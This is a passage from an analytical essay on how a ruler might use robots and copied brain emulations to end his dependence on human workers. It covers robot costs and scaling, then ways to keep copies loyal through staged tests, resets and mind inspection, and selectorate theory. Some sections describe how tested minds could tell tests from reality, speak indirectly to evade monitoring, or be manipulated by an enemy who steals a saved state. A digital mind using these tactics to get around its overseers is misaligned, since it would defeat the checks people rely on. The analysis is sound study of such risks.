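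She would then have to get used to a different body. People adapt quickly to some changes. Someone wearing goggles that shift the view sideways misses a target at first but usually hits it again within a few dozen throws. Learning to use an excavator takes weeks. An emulation might need months to master a robot whose wrist turns all the way round or whose hand has three fingers, but only one copy would have to learn.

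Touch is a harder problem. The palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibres. The Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson filmed a volunteer lighting a match before and after an anaesthetic numbed the fingertips. Afterwards, the volunteer could still see the match and move normally, but fumbled repeatedly and took several times as long. An emulated electrician working through a robot with poor touch would have similar trouble. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the robot maker Figure, describes adding fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras to the company's latest model. Engineers would have to translate signals from sensors like these into the ones an emulated brain would normally receive from skin.

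Delay is a smaller obstacle for emulated workers running at ordinary human speed. A signal in optical fibre takes about ten milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back, much less time than a person takes to react to a touch. In 2001 the surgeon Jacques Marescaux, in New York, used robot arms to remove the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg, although he saw each movement about 155 milliseconds after making it. A ruler could therefore keep his emulated electricians hundreds of kilometres from the robots they steered, but he would still depend on the cable between them, which somebody could cut.

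The main obstacle is probably cost. If an emulation needs 10,000 chips, as the 2025 estimate implies, and each chip costs the $2 an hour that 80,000 Hours uses in an example, an emulated electrician would cost $20,000 an hour, far more than a human one. Using emulations to steer robots would make economic sense only if they became thousands of times cheaper or if each one steered only briefly. Human operators already work in the second way. 1X's home robot NEO does simple chores by itself, and its owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder ones, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. If each robot needed help 5% of the time, one copy could look after up to twenty robots, provided their needs didn't overlap.

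Steered robots could also train their own replacements. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* estimates that a general-purpose robot model needs tens of millions of hours of data from real machines, and that about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. Five thousand robots steered around the clock by copies of good craftspeople would record nearly 44 million hours in a year. At $20,000 an hour, that would cost almost $900 billion, so a government would more likely pay people to do it. Figure already does something similar. Леви writes in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* ("Figure's approach is built on pre-training") that more than 86,000 people a week film their everyday activities for the company, which gains about 35 minutes of video every second. They are giving the company the kind of skill that manual workers could once withhold, and any one of them can quit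 without slowing it down.

### Robots that work on their own

About five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most are arms that repeat a programmed movement on a line built around them. They would be of little use to a ruler who needed to run ports, farmhouses and substations. Those places were designed for people, so companies have started making humanoid robots to work in them. The research firm International Data counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. Buyers do not put all of them to work. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, writes that people have not seen humanoids from Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, as useful beyond entertainment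 and research.

ZhaoFeng Mechanical's wheel-bearing factory in China is a good example of what humanoid robots already in use do. About a dozen Kuavo robots load and unload parts there. At first they could not grip the parts steadily, so engineers put them through about 15,000 practice grasps. They now succeed more than 98% of the time, but take 35 to 40 seconds per part, where a skilled worker takes about 15. At that speed, a 2% failure rate would mean about two failures an hour per robot. In their first year they handled over 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours. One robot would need only 600 to 700 hours to handle 60,000 parts at its normal speed, so the 1,000 hours is probably the total for the whole group, or about 80 hours each. A City News Service article predicts that humanoids will not do wiring, welding or painting in car production for at least eight years.

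Results from a BMW plant in South Carolina are similar. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month trial in which the robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over about 1,250 hours. Figure aimed for over 99% of loads to be correct and no human interventions during a shift, but did not publish how often it met these targets. The forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space, broke more than any other part. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* ("Humanoids in car factories are still losing to people") notes that the robot did only one task, in a space prepared for it, while the people nearby switched between jobs and dealt with whatever went wrong. BMW Group (2026) has since begun a project with the newer Figure 03 at the same plant, and Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*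 describes its task as putting incoming parts in the right order.

Factories generally want much higher reliability than these robots have shown. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Melonee Wise, formerly of the robot maker Agility, says that a factory with 99% reliability loses about five hours a month, and that a stopped line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Many customers therefore expect 99.99%. She says Agility has reached that in some specific applications but not with a general-purpose robot.

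The best recent evidence on how robots perform in unfamiliar places comes from Figure's own test of its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes, where the robot had never seen the rooms or the objects it had to handle. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket in at most a minute per toy, fold towels with their corners within an inch of each other in at most three minutes per towel, and make a bed. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot only partly succeeded or if a person had to step in for safety. The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), while a version without the pre-training on human video managed about 9%. These are the company's figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has peer-reviewed them. A robot that succeeded 56% of the time would complete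 ten such chores in a row about once in 300 tries, if failures were independent.

Robots have also started to do some of the work that copies would depend on. At an industrial fair in Shanghai in September 2026, the Chinese company AgiBot showed a robot inserting optical modules of the kind that link servers in AI data centres, a job that requires millimetre precision. Flexiv, another company, uses robot arms to install memory cards in a Shanghai factory. If robots like these became reliable, a ruler could replace some data-centre technicians long before he could replace plumbers, because server racks are much more uniform than old bathrooms.

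Employers' published plans are modest. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes an agreement to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years, if trials succeed. Renault hopes to go from ten humanoids at the end of 2026 to 350 a year later. Shanghai is aiming for 8,000 on its production lines by 2028. By comparison, a third of American working hours is equivalent to the work of about 50 million people.

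### What an hour of robot work costs

Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, forecasts that the cost of running a humanoid robot will fall below $1 an hour. He assumes that a robot priced at $100,000 lasts three years, works around the clock and needs maintenance costing a third of its price each year, which comes to $7.60 an hour. He adds up to $10 an hour for running the AI and three cents for electricity, bringing the total for an early 2025 robot to roughly $18 an hour. He expects the robot's price to fall by 20% each time total production doubles, and the cost of the AI to fall threefold a year, becoming negligible within six years.

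Prices have fallen faster than Todd's rule predicts. He put production at about 10,000 robots a year. Shipments in early 2026 imply roughly 50,000 a year, which by his rule would bring the price down to about $60,000. International Data valued the market for the first half of 2026 at $740 million, or about $30,000 per robot shipped. SemiAnalysis reports that Unitree cut its price from over $50,000 to $27,300 within 12 to 18 months. Industrial systems cost more, at 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns (roughly $100,000 to $230,000) according to the consultancy Nexery.

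Todd's other assumptions have held up less well. Nobody has shown a humanoid doing useful work around the clock for three years, and the robots at ZhaoFeng take about 2.5 times as long as a person. The table applies his figures for robot lifetime and maintenance costs to different prices and working hours, and leaves out electricity, AI and supervision. The 1,250 hours in one row is about the total that Figure's robots worked at BMW in 11 months.

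| Robot price | Hours worked per year | Cost per robot hour | Cost of doing one human hour's work at 2.5 times the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 8,760 | $7.60 | $19 |
| $30,000 | 8,760 | $2.30 | $5.70 |
| $30,000 | 1,250 | $16 | $40 |
| $10,000 | 8,760 | $0.76 | $1.90 |
| $2,000 | 8,760 | $0.15 | $0.38 |

The newsletter General Robots suggests that a worker in an American warehouse costs about $30 an hour in total. A $30,000 robot would cost much less per hour if it worked all the time, but more if it worked as little as the robots at BMW. General Robots puts the total cost of a robot at $26,000 a year, including some human supervision. *The Sub-10-Dollar Hourly Wage*, by the investment bank William Blair, forecasts costs below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. Todd's figure of $1 is possible later, but it depends more on robots' speed and reliability than on their manufacturing cost.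 A ruler might also pay more than a company would for workers that can't refuse orders.

### People with a copied expert in their ear

Until robots improve, people will be the cheapest source of manual labour. A copy of an experienced technician could watch through a worker's camera glasses and tell him which breaker to open and how far to turn the valve. The worker would need steady hands and some common sense, but much less training. Many manual jobs already require little training. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that about 90% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers need more than a short demonstration but no more than a month of preparation. Novices guided by a copied expert might be able to do some electrical repairs after a similar period. However, nobody has tested this with emulations, and some skills, such as welding, depend on physical practice.

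Workers' leverage depends on whether a ruler can replace them before their absence does serious damage. Suppose it takes four years to train a skilled worker, but only four weeks to train a novice who takes instructions from a copy. If miners stop work when power stations have two months of coal in stock, the ruler can train novices before the coal runs out, which he couldn't do if replacing the miners took years. But if a power station's control crew walks out, the lights may go off within hours, and four weeks is still too long. Copied experts would therefore weaken the leverage of miners and builders a good deal, but would have less effect on workers whose absence is felt at once, unless the ruler kept trained reserves.

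Copying would also increase the supply of manual workers. 80,000 Hours expects wages to boom early in the automation of office work, because the tasks AI can't yet do, many of them manual, become bottlenecks. But if copies took over the two-thirds of working hours that are not physical, tens of millions of clerks and accountants would be looking for other work, and copies could teach them through an earpiece to install solar panels. Wages would rise only if demand for manual work grew faster than the number of people able to do it. A ruler could also bring in workers from abroad.

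Directed workers can still refuse, or do damage without refusing. In 1944 the American Office of Strategic Services wrote a manual on sabotage that people in occupied Europe could carry out without special tools or training. Its suggestions included working slowly and letting cutting tools go blunt. A copy watching through a camera would catch some of this, and could compare one worker's speed with that of thousands of others. But the copy couldn't feel whether a worker had tightened a bolt properly. Sending a second worker to check would take more labour, and would work only if the two didn't cover for each other.

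### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research institute Forethought, argue that these sources of physical labour would come in sequence. Their scenario assumes AI that can do all cognitive work, but a large enough copied workforce could fill that role.

They expect AI-directed human labour to come first. Expert instruction would make physical workers more productive, and they argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Moving every American office worker into physical work would roughly triple the hours available, so a tenfold rise would still require each hour to become more than three times as productive. That might be possible in countries whose factories are far behind the best, but much harder in factories that are already well run.

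In the next stage, fully autonomous factories use robots instead of human workers to make more robots, along with the factories, power stations and chips that these need. Davidson and Hadshar argue that with existing physical technology the whole system could copy itself about once a year. If a set of machines needs no people and produces enough in a year to build a second set, there will be two sets after one year and four after two. An ordinary economy can't do this because building more factories doesn't produce more workers to run them.

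Their final stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things to order and copy themselves within days or weeks. No one has built such machines. The case for them is partly based on biology, since fruit flies can reproduce in little more than a week.

The one-year figure has some independent support. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Damon Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He also gets a doubling time of about a year, even with heavy regulation. Growth is slower in a model from the research group Epoch AI. According to 80,000 Hours, output in that model grows by 30% a year if a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000, so it would double about every 2.6 years.

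Materials and energy probably don't prevent such growth at first. Binder thinks scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, and Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to become the limit before materials do. A billion robots using 0.3 kilowatts each would take less than a tenth of the world's present electricity. Steering them with emulations would take far more. An emulation running on 10,000 chips would use about 7 megawatts, so a million of them would need roughly twice the electricity the world now generates. Both arguments about materials concern how far growth can go, but a ruler also cares how soon he can get the copper, and new mines often take more than a decade to open.

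Supply chains are a bigger difficulty. Todd calculated from the weight of what the world's car factories produce that, if converted, they could make about a billion robots a year. A commenter on Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* objected that the final factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on several tiers of suppliers, and a robot needs many more precise joints than a car, each of which somebody has to test and calibrate. The commenter thought scaling up would take 20 years. William Blair's analysts say that motors and joints account for more than half of a humanoid's cost, and many of them need powerful magnets made with rare-earth metals, most of which come from China. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on magnets had affected production of Tesla's humanoid.

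Any step that still needs people also limits growth. Suppose robots do 95% of the work of making a robot and people do the other 5%. A fixed number of people can then make at most twenty times as many robots as they could without help, however many robots join them. Once production reaches that limit, output can't double again until robots take over the remaining 5%, and the people who do that work can stop production. Figure's factory, which can make 12,000 robots a year, is due to start using the company's own robots in 2026, but no factory is close to running without people.

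### How long manual workers would keep their leverage

Suppose a ruler has 50,000 robots that can do any manual job, including building more robots, and wants 50 million, about enough for all the physical work in a country the size of the United States. If the stock doubles every D years, then after t years he has

50,000 × 2^(t/D).

| Years since the start | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2.6 years |
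|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 1.6 million | 190,000 |
| 10 | 51 million | 720,000 |
| 20 | Target long passed | 10 million |
| 26 | Target long passed | 51 million |

The ruler would need people for part of the work for about ten years at the faster growth rate and 26 at the slower one. If the starting number of robots were off by a factor of two, these periods would change by only one doubling time. If a robot lasts three years, replacing worn-out ones takes an eighth of production at the faster rate and about 45% at the slower one. These periods begin only when robots can do every job in the chain, which on the evidence of late 2026 they can't. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* describes even ordinary full-scale deployment as "years away".

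A ruler could ignore strikes before he had 50 million robots, because he would presumably start by replacing the people who could hurt him fastest. Ten data centres with 300 technicians each employ 3,000 people. Even if he needed several robots per person, 50,000 robots could run the data centres, with some left over to run their power stations and guard them. The technicians, who could shut down every copy within days by refusing to work, might therefore lose their leverage in the first year. Farmers and builders could keep theirs for decades, but a ruler can usually go without new buildings for longer than he can go without electricity.

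The number of robots needed to replace soldiers and police is harder to estimate. A few thousand armed robots might protect a palace, but controlling a large country could take hundreds of thousands. If the ruler needed two million robots in total for force, electricity, food and transport, he would have them after about five years at the faster rate and fourteen at the slower. Until then, he would still need enough human soldiers who were willing to act against the rest of the population.

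Rivalry between states could shorten the period of dependence on human labour. Binder argues that competition makes it hard for any country to forgo fast industrial growth. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* One plausible reason is that they can take land and override unions. But a government that fears falling behind will also want its remaining workers to cooperate, and they could ask for a lot in return.

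The people building the robots might ask mainly for money. They would probably be very well paid, and a strike would cost each of them a good wage to prevent something years away. A ruler could promise to keep supporting them after the robots took over, but by then they could no longer enforce that promise by striking. To protect themselves, they would need to win something that would outlast the value of their labour, such as control of the power supply, while he still needed their work.

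## Keeping copies loyal by testing, resetting and replacing them

A ruler with enough robots to ignore a strike by his technicians could still face one by his copies. If the copied grid engineer refused to cut off a rebellious city, or kept finding technical reasons for delay, she would have the same leverage as the power workers of Berlin had in 1920. (Whether an emulated person could refuse in any fuller sense, when her employer can pause or delete her, is a wider question.)

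To prevent this, Shulman proposed that an operator pick a template with suitable motives, test copies of her in staged situations and inspect the software that runs them. If the copies seem trustworthy, the operator saves their state, starts the workforce from it, and replaces each copy with a fresh one before the old copy's values can change. Nobody has done this to an emulation, but psychologists have tried some of these steps on people.

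### Finding somebody suitable

Shulman looks mainly for people who would accept deletion. Some might accept it because they agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. The survey is weak evidence about copies, because its question was about a replacement for someone, not another copy who already exists. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death, especially if another copy would take up their plans and commitments.

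Training could strengthen these motives. Shulman points out that even an emulation who cared only about her own future copies would want them to care about one another.

But a copy that accepts deletion might still refuse orders, just as a soldier willing to die for her country might die trying to stop a coup. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, argued that shared values would achieve little unless the copies put the wishes of a particular chain of command above their own lives. A critic of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, writing on Econlib, similarly thinks that robot-like emulations would belong to their human owners' teams instead of forming their own clans. Such copies would suit a ruler, but if they obey whoever is in charge, they would also obey anyone who seized the computers.

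Suitable people may be very rare, but a ruler needs only a few to copy. If one adult in 100,000 has the right temperament, a country with 50 million adults has 500 of them, ten times as many as a ruler would need for fifty templates. Few of the 500 would be leading experts, since an occupation with 5,000 members would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of including a suitable person. A ruler would therefore probably have to scan loyal people and train their copies for skilled work.

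### Testing copies and reading their minds

To test a copy, the operator could offer her a bribe, order her to arrest a friend or tell her that the ruler has died. The operator could then start another copy from the same saved state and repeat the test with one detail changed. Neither copy would know about the other, and a copy that saw through the deception could not warn the next one.

Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, which began at Yale in 1961, show how such tests can mislead. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 men continued to the highest shock level. Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2019 that in 18 of 23 versions, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. Copies who suspected a test might likewise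 seem more obedient than they would be outside one.

If a disloyal copy can never tell a test from reality, she has to behave loyally all the time, which is all the ruler wants. The danger comes from events she can recognise as real. Operators control everything an emulation sees and hears, so they can easily fake a bribe. Faking a revolution would be much harder, because the copy might expect to speak to thousands of outsiders who each know their own neighbourhood in detail.

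Passing many tests also does not rule out refusals. If no copy refuses in n independent trials, the true refusal rate is probably below about 3/n (with 95% confidence). After 10,000 trials without a refusal, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 refusals in a workforce of a million. But testing 10,000 copies of one saved state in the same scene does not provide independent trials, because it amounts to asking one person the same question 10,000 times. The operator would need thousands of different scenes.

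Shulman does not explain how inspecting the software would reveal loyalties. Brain scans of living people suggest this could be difficult. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues tested a scanning method for detecting concealed knowledge. It was completely accurate until they taught participants to make tiny finger and toe movements at chosen moments, which reduced accuracy to 33%. Inspectors of an emulation would have far better data, since they could record every simulated neuron and compare a copy that had heard about a plot with an otherwise identical one that hadn't. They would still have to work out which differences indicated sympathy with the plotters.

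In the blog post *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson expects that operators will be able to read the surface of an emulation's mind, but thinks this would add little to hearing everything she says. Rebels could talk indirectly, and some of the enforcers would be lazy, corrupt or rebellious themselves. The people who choose the templates, run the tests and store the saved states would therefore have enormous power over a ruler who could not check their work. If he gave these jobs to copies, he would have to rely on the same tests to judge whether those copies were loyal.

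### Superorganisms in a constitution or a tyranny

In a superorganism, related emulations sacrifice themselves for aims they share, which may not be the ruler's. They might serve him because they agree with him, but they could also decide that he was an obstacle to those aims.

Because a saved copy keeps its loyalties, Shulman's method could preserve either a constitution or a dictatorship. Constitutions often fail when the soldiers and judges who should enforce them change their minds or take bribes. Dictatorships can fail in the same way, and their officials' children may not believe in the cause. Enforcers whose loyalties never changed would make both kinds of government last longer.

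He also describes how rival states could use copies to inspect each other. Each state would contribute copies of its own template to a joint team, which would work inside software that all the states could examine. Members could send only short, public messages, and each could raise the alarm independently. Regularly resetting the team to saved states would make it forget any military secrets it had seen. A constitutional government could use the same arrangement at home, where different parties would choose templates and the copies would watch one another. Under a tyranny, one faction would choose all the templates and hold all the saved states.

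Shulman uses nuclear war to illustrate what either government could do with such forces. Suppose a country can destroy its enemy with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of its own inhabitants. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could treat the losses as routine deletions and rebuild its numbers on captured hardware. Soldiers' unwillingness to die has limited what rulers can ask of them, and this limit would disappear.

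### Hanson's reply

*Shulman On Superorgs* attributes to Shulman the intuition that a mind's values are like a file small enough to store in every part of a large system. Hanson doubts that anyone could separate the values of a large mind from the rest of it. When parts of a system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. He points out that evolution and human institutions have achieved much more agreement on small scales than on large ones. Values are more unified within one brain than within a species, and within a firm than within a nation.

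Hanson adds that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. For example, two copies of the engineer who both want to keep the lights on could each divert power to the same spare line and overload it because neither knows what the other is doing. He also thinks that making people more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility, because evolution and culture have long shaped people to be loyal members of teams. And a workforce of short-lived copies would innovate less, because they could not merge what they had learned.

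Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gain more cheaply. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, and this did not require devotion to a superorganism. A clan would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving its members, and applying them within the clan would cost little extra.

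This argument is persuasive for most of a workforce. A ruler who wants transformers inspected can pay for it, whatever the inspector thinks of him. But somebody has to enforce the contracts. Pay alone may not persuade a police officer to fire on a crowd, and it won't keep her loyal if a rival offers more. A ruler therefore needs shared values mainly among the copies who guard him, control the computers and supervise the others.

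Shulman's best answer to the rest of the reply is that his method does not require anyone to locate an emulation's values. The operator saves the whole mind, so each fresh copy has the original loyalties wherever the brain stores them. Organisms and firms have never been able to return to an earlier state, so their history is a poor guide. Checking would also take less work than Hanson suggests, because one set of tests covers every copy started from a saved state. Ten thousand trials of ten hours each would take 100,000 hours, which is about as much time as 20,000 copies working around the clock put in over five hours.

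Hanson mainly disputed Shulman's claim that superorganisms could grow to cover a civilisation, but a ruler does not need one that large. In a note added to his reply, Hanson accepted that workers copied from one intensely trained emulation would find it easier to coordinate on values, and so would coordinate a bit better. A police force would be about the right size for this kind of coordination.

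### Resetting and learning

Replacing a copy erases whatever it has learned since its state was saved. Suppose a job takes 200 hours to learn and a copy does nothing useful until it has learned it. If the operator replaces each copy after T hours, the useful share of its time is

(T − 200)/T, or zero if T is less than 200.

If the operator takes a snapshot of a trained copy and starts all the others from it, they are useful at once. But the job will keep changing. If a copy needs two hours to catch up on each week since the snapshot, every copy started ten weeks after the snapshot will need 20 hours to catch up.

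The last column of the table shows how many copies out of a million would be disloyal at any moment if each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of turning against the ruler and stayed hostile until replaced. That hourly rate is invented. At that rate, someone working 2,000 hours a year would turn about once in 50 years.

| Copies replaced every | Useful time, no snapshot after training | Useful time, new snapshot | Useful time, snapshot ten weeks old | Disloyal copies per million |
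|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| 100 hours | 0% | 100% | 80% | 500 |
| 1,000 hours | 80% | 100% | 98% | 5,000 |

The ruler needs a snapshot taken after training, because otherwise he must accept long-lived copies or get no work at all. While the snapshot is new, he can replace copies every ten hours and lose only what they would have learned on the job, but this advantage disappears within weeks unless he keeps the snapshot up to date. One copy could study the changes for two hours a week, and the operator would then test her and save her state again. After ten years, the latest snapshot would contain 1,240 hours of experience since the original scan, including the first training. Her values would have had little time to drift, since that is 31 weeks at 40 hours a week, compared with about 20,000 hours of work for a human official.

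But those 1,240 hours would include the news most likely to change her mind. If a new law requires her to cut off power to families of dissidents, she has to learn about it to do her job. Resetting her to a state from before the law would not help, because each fresh copy would hear about it for the first time and might object. Resets could even make cruel work harder to carry out. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German reserve police battalion that shot Jews in occupied Poland. He finds that the first massacre distressed many of the men, but that they grew used to killing. Copies replaced every day would face each massacre as if it were their first, unless the operator saved the state of one who had become hardened.

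The writer Holden Karnofsky suggested that a government could reset a virtual society whenever its rulers were about to lose power. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson calls large-scale resets "crazy expensive". He argues that emulations would have to do most of the real work, and that copies from generations ago would know only how to work in a world that no longer existed. A commenter replied that the government could reset the minds but keep information such as research results. That would lower the cost, but only for knowledge that somebody had written down.

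Hanson thinks a regime that spends heavily on control will lose to rivals that don't, unless it is a world government or a state that can defend itself with far fewer resources than others need to attack it. He says he does worry about those two cases.

### When every copy objects to the same order

Copies from one saved state would probably turn disloyal for the same reason on the same day, but the table treats each copy's disloyalty as independent. In the best-known version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 14 of the 40 men disobeyed, and they stopped at six different points. If a ruler had scanned one of the 40 at random and copied him a thousand times, there would have been a 65% chance that all the copies obeyed to the end and a 35% chance that they all stopped, nearly all at the same point. With a thousand different men, he could have counted on roughly 650 to obey to the end.

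A single copy who refuses has almost no bargaining power. Another commenter on Hanson's post compares emulated workers to dairy cows in a world with a photocopier for cows, where the farmer can always make a more productive and less fussy one. But if a copy refuses because of a conviction she had when scanned, a replacement from the same saved state will share it. The ruler then needs a different saved state or a different template, and training one for the job would take time he may not have.

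The same similarity makes refusals easier to predict. A ruler could give a planned order to one copy in a simulated office and see what she did. If she refused, he could reword the order or drop it, and nobody outside would know. Kapp had no such way to test his troops in 1920. Copied soldiers would therefore be least reliable in emergencies nobody had rehearsed.

An enemy who stole a saved state could use the same technique, trying thousands of lies, threats and appeals on copies of it until one worked, then broadcasting that one to the entire workforce. Uniform crops carry a similar risk. In 1970 about 85% of American maize shared an inherited weakness to one fungus, which destroyed roughly 15% of the national crop.

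### Mixing templates

A ruler could reduce the danger by dividing each job among copies of several templates. Suppose each template has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a particular order, and all its copies refuse if it does. With equal numbers of copies from each template, the chances are as follows.

| Templates sharing the work | Chance that most copies refuse | Chance that some copies refuse |
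|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 11 | 0.0006% | 43% |

On average, 5% of the copies refuse in every row, but adding templates makes a general mutiny much less likely and a partial one much more common. A partial mutiny matters less if the remaining copies can do the same work. If the ruler instead gave each of the eleven templates a different essential job, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would object, which could stop the whole government.

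The true benefit would be smaller, because the objections would not be independent. A ruler who chose eleven people for the same kind of obedience and trained them the same way might find that they all refused the same orders. He could pick people with very different backgrounds and convictions, but then he would have more convictions to accommodate. One template might refuse to close churches and another to seize farms. He would have to avoid both orders, or give each order to copies who would carry it out and hope that the others, who might also be armed, did not try to stop them.

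## Selectorate theory when key supporters can be copied

Rulers have usually secured the loyalty of the people they need by rewarding them and letting them see what they would lose under another ruler. A ruler with a copied workforce would still have to do this for anyone he needed, such as a data-centre manager or a template with demands of her own. Selectorate theory, from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, is a formal account of how much a ruler must give supporters to keep them loyal.

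### Supporters and possible supporters

The theory describes every government by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone who could become one of the supporters that keep a leader in power. The winning coalition (W) is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader must have. In a democracy, S is the electorate and W is about half of it, or less under some electoral rules. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2019), a set of university lecture slides, gives an autocracy's equivalents as the members of a ruling party for S and its central committee for W.

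A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and well-paid posts, which go only to coalition members. He can also provide public goods, such as honest courts and national defence, which everyone enjoys. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) explains the choice with a leader who has $1,000 to spend. If he spends it all on a public good, everyone in the country gets something worth $20. If he has ten supporters, he can instead give each $100, and they will prefer the cash. If he has a hundred, he can give each only $10, so they will prefer the public good. The two options are equal at fifty supporters, when each would get $20 in cash.

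Loyalty depends on the ratio of W, the number of supporters a ruler needs, to S, the number of people he could draw them from. A challenger can promise a general anything to make her switch sides, but once in power he will choose the coalition that suits him best, and she can't know beforehand whether she will be in it. Her chance is W/S. If W is 100 and S is 10,000, it is one in a hundred, so she will probably stay loyal even if the current ruler pays her badly. Leaders therefore do best with a small W and a large S. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe leaders' favourite arrangement as "autocratic regimes with universal suffrage", which implies rigged elections.

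The book's best-known example is King Leopold II. During his reign, Belgium's governments answered to a parliament and a growing electorate, and they gave all adult men the vote and limited child labour. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he depended mainly on a private army, whose men used forced labour, murder and mutilation to extract rubber. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because ministers made most of Belgium's policy and Leopold might have behaved differently there without them.

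### What loyalty costs

A simplified version of the model leaves out public goods and personal liking. Each year the ruler has a budget R and pays an amount x to each of his W supporters. A supporter values a payment next year at d times the same payment now, so if d = 0.9, she values $100 next year at $90. Staying loyal forever is worth x + dx + d²x + ... = x/(1 − d) to her.

A challenger can offer to spend the entire budget on his supporters in his first year, giving each of them R/W. After that he will pay x, as the present ruler does, and anyone who switched sides has a W/S chance of still being in the coalition. The ruler therefore survives if

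x/(1 − d) ≥ R/W + (d/(1 − d))(W/S)x.

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d), moving the terms in x to the left and multiplying by W gives the smallest total that will keep him in power:

Wx = (1 − d)R / (1 − dW/S).

The survival condition in the model published by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also includes terms for public goods and for how much each supporter likes the leader. Without those terms, and with private goods valued at what they cost, it reduces to this formula.

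The table uses d = 0.9, a budget of $1 billion a year and 100 supporters.

| W/S | Share of the budget the ruler must pay out | Pay per supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.1% | $1.01 million |
| 0.5 | 18.2% | $1.82 million |
| 1 | 100% | $10 million |

In the first row, a challenger can offer each supporter $10 million, about ten times her present pay. This is just too little to win her over, because she would get it once and then have only a 1% chance of being paid again. In the last row, she is certain to keep her place under any ruler, so the current ruler has to match the challenger's whole offer. Most of the increase comes after W/S = 0.9, where the ruler still has to pay only 53% of that offer.

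The last row also depends on what it takes to remove the ruler. In the 2002 model, a challenger needs W supporters and must also leave the leader with fewer than W. Once W exceeds about half of S, the leader can survive by keeping just enough people to stop the challenger from reaching W. His costs then fall as W rises, so the formula no longer applies. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) uses a harsher rule, under which the leader falls if any one member of his coalition backs the challenger. The formula then holds up to W/S = 1. This rule suits supporters who could each stop the government alone, such as the only engineer who can restart its computers.

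### Who gains when the coalition shrinks

Suppose copying lets a ruler who needed 100 supporters out of 10,000 manage with ten. The total he pays them hardly changes, falling from 10.1% of the budget to 10.0%, because a challenger would also have fewer people to pay and could offer each of them more. The ten remaining supporters therefore get about $10 million each instead of $1 million.

People who were never in the coalition lose the most when it shrinks. In the *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* version of the model, the leader provides public goods in proportion to W, the size of the coalition, so a coalition one-tenth the size means one-tenth of the public goods. The leader keeps more of the budget because he spends less on everyone else.

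The remaining supporters would have good reason to help him. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that members of a small coalition want it to become smaller, provided they stay in it. Each general might favour copying the other generals' staff but not her own.

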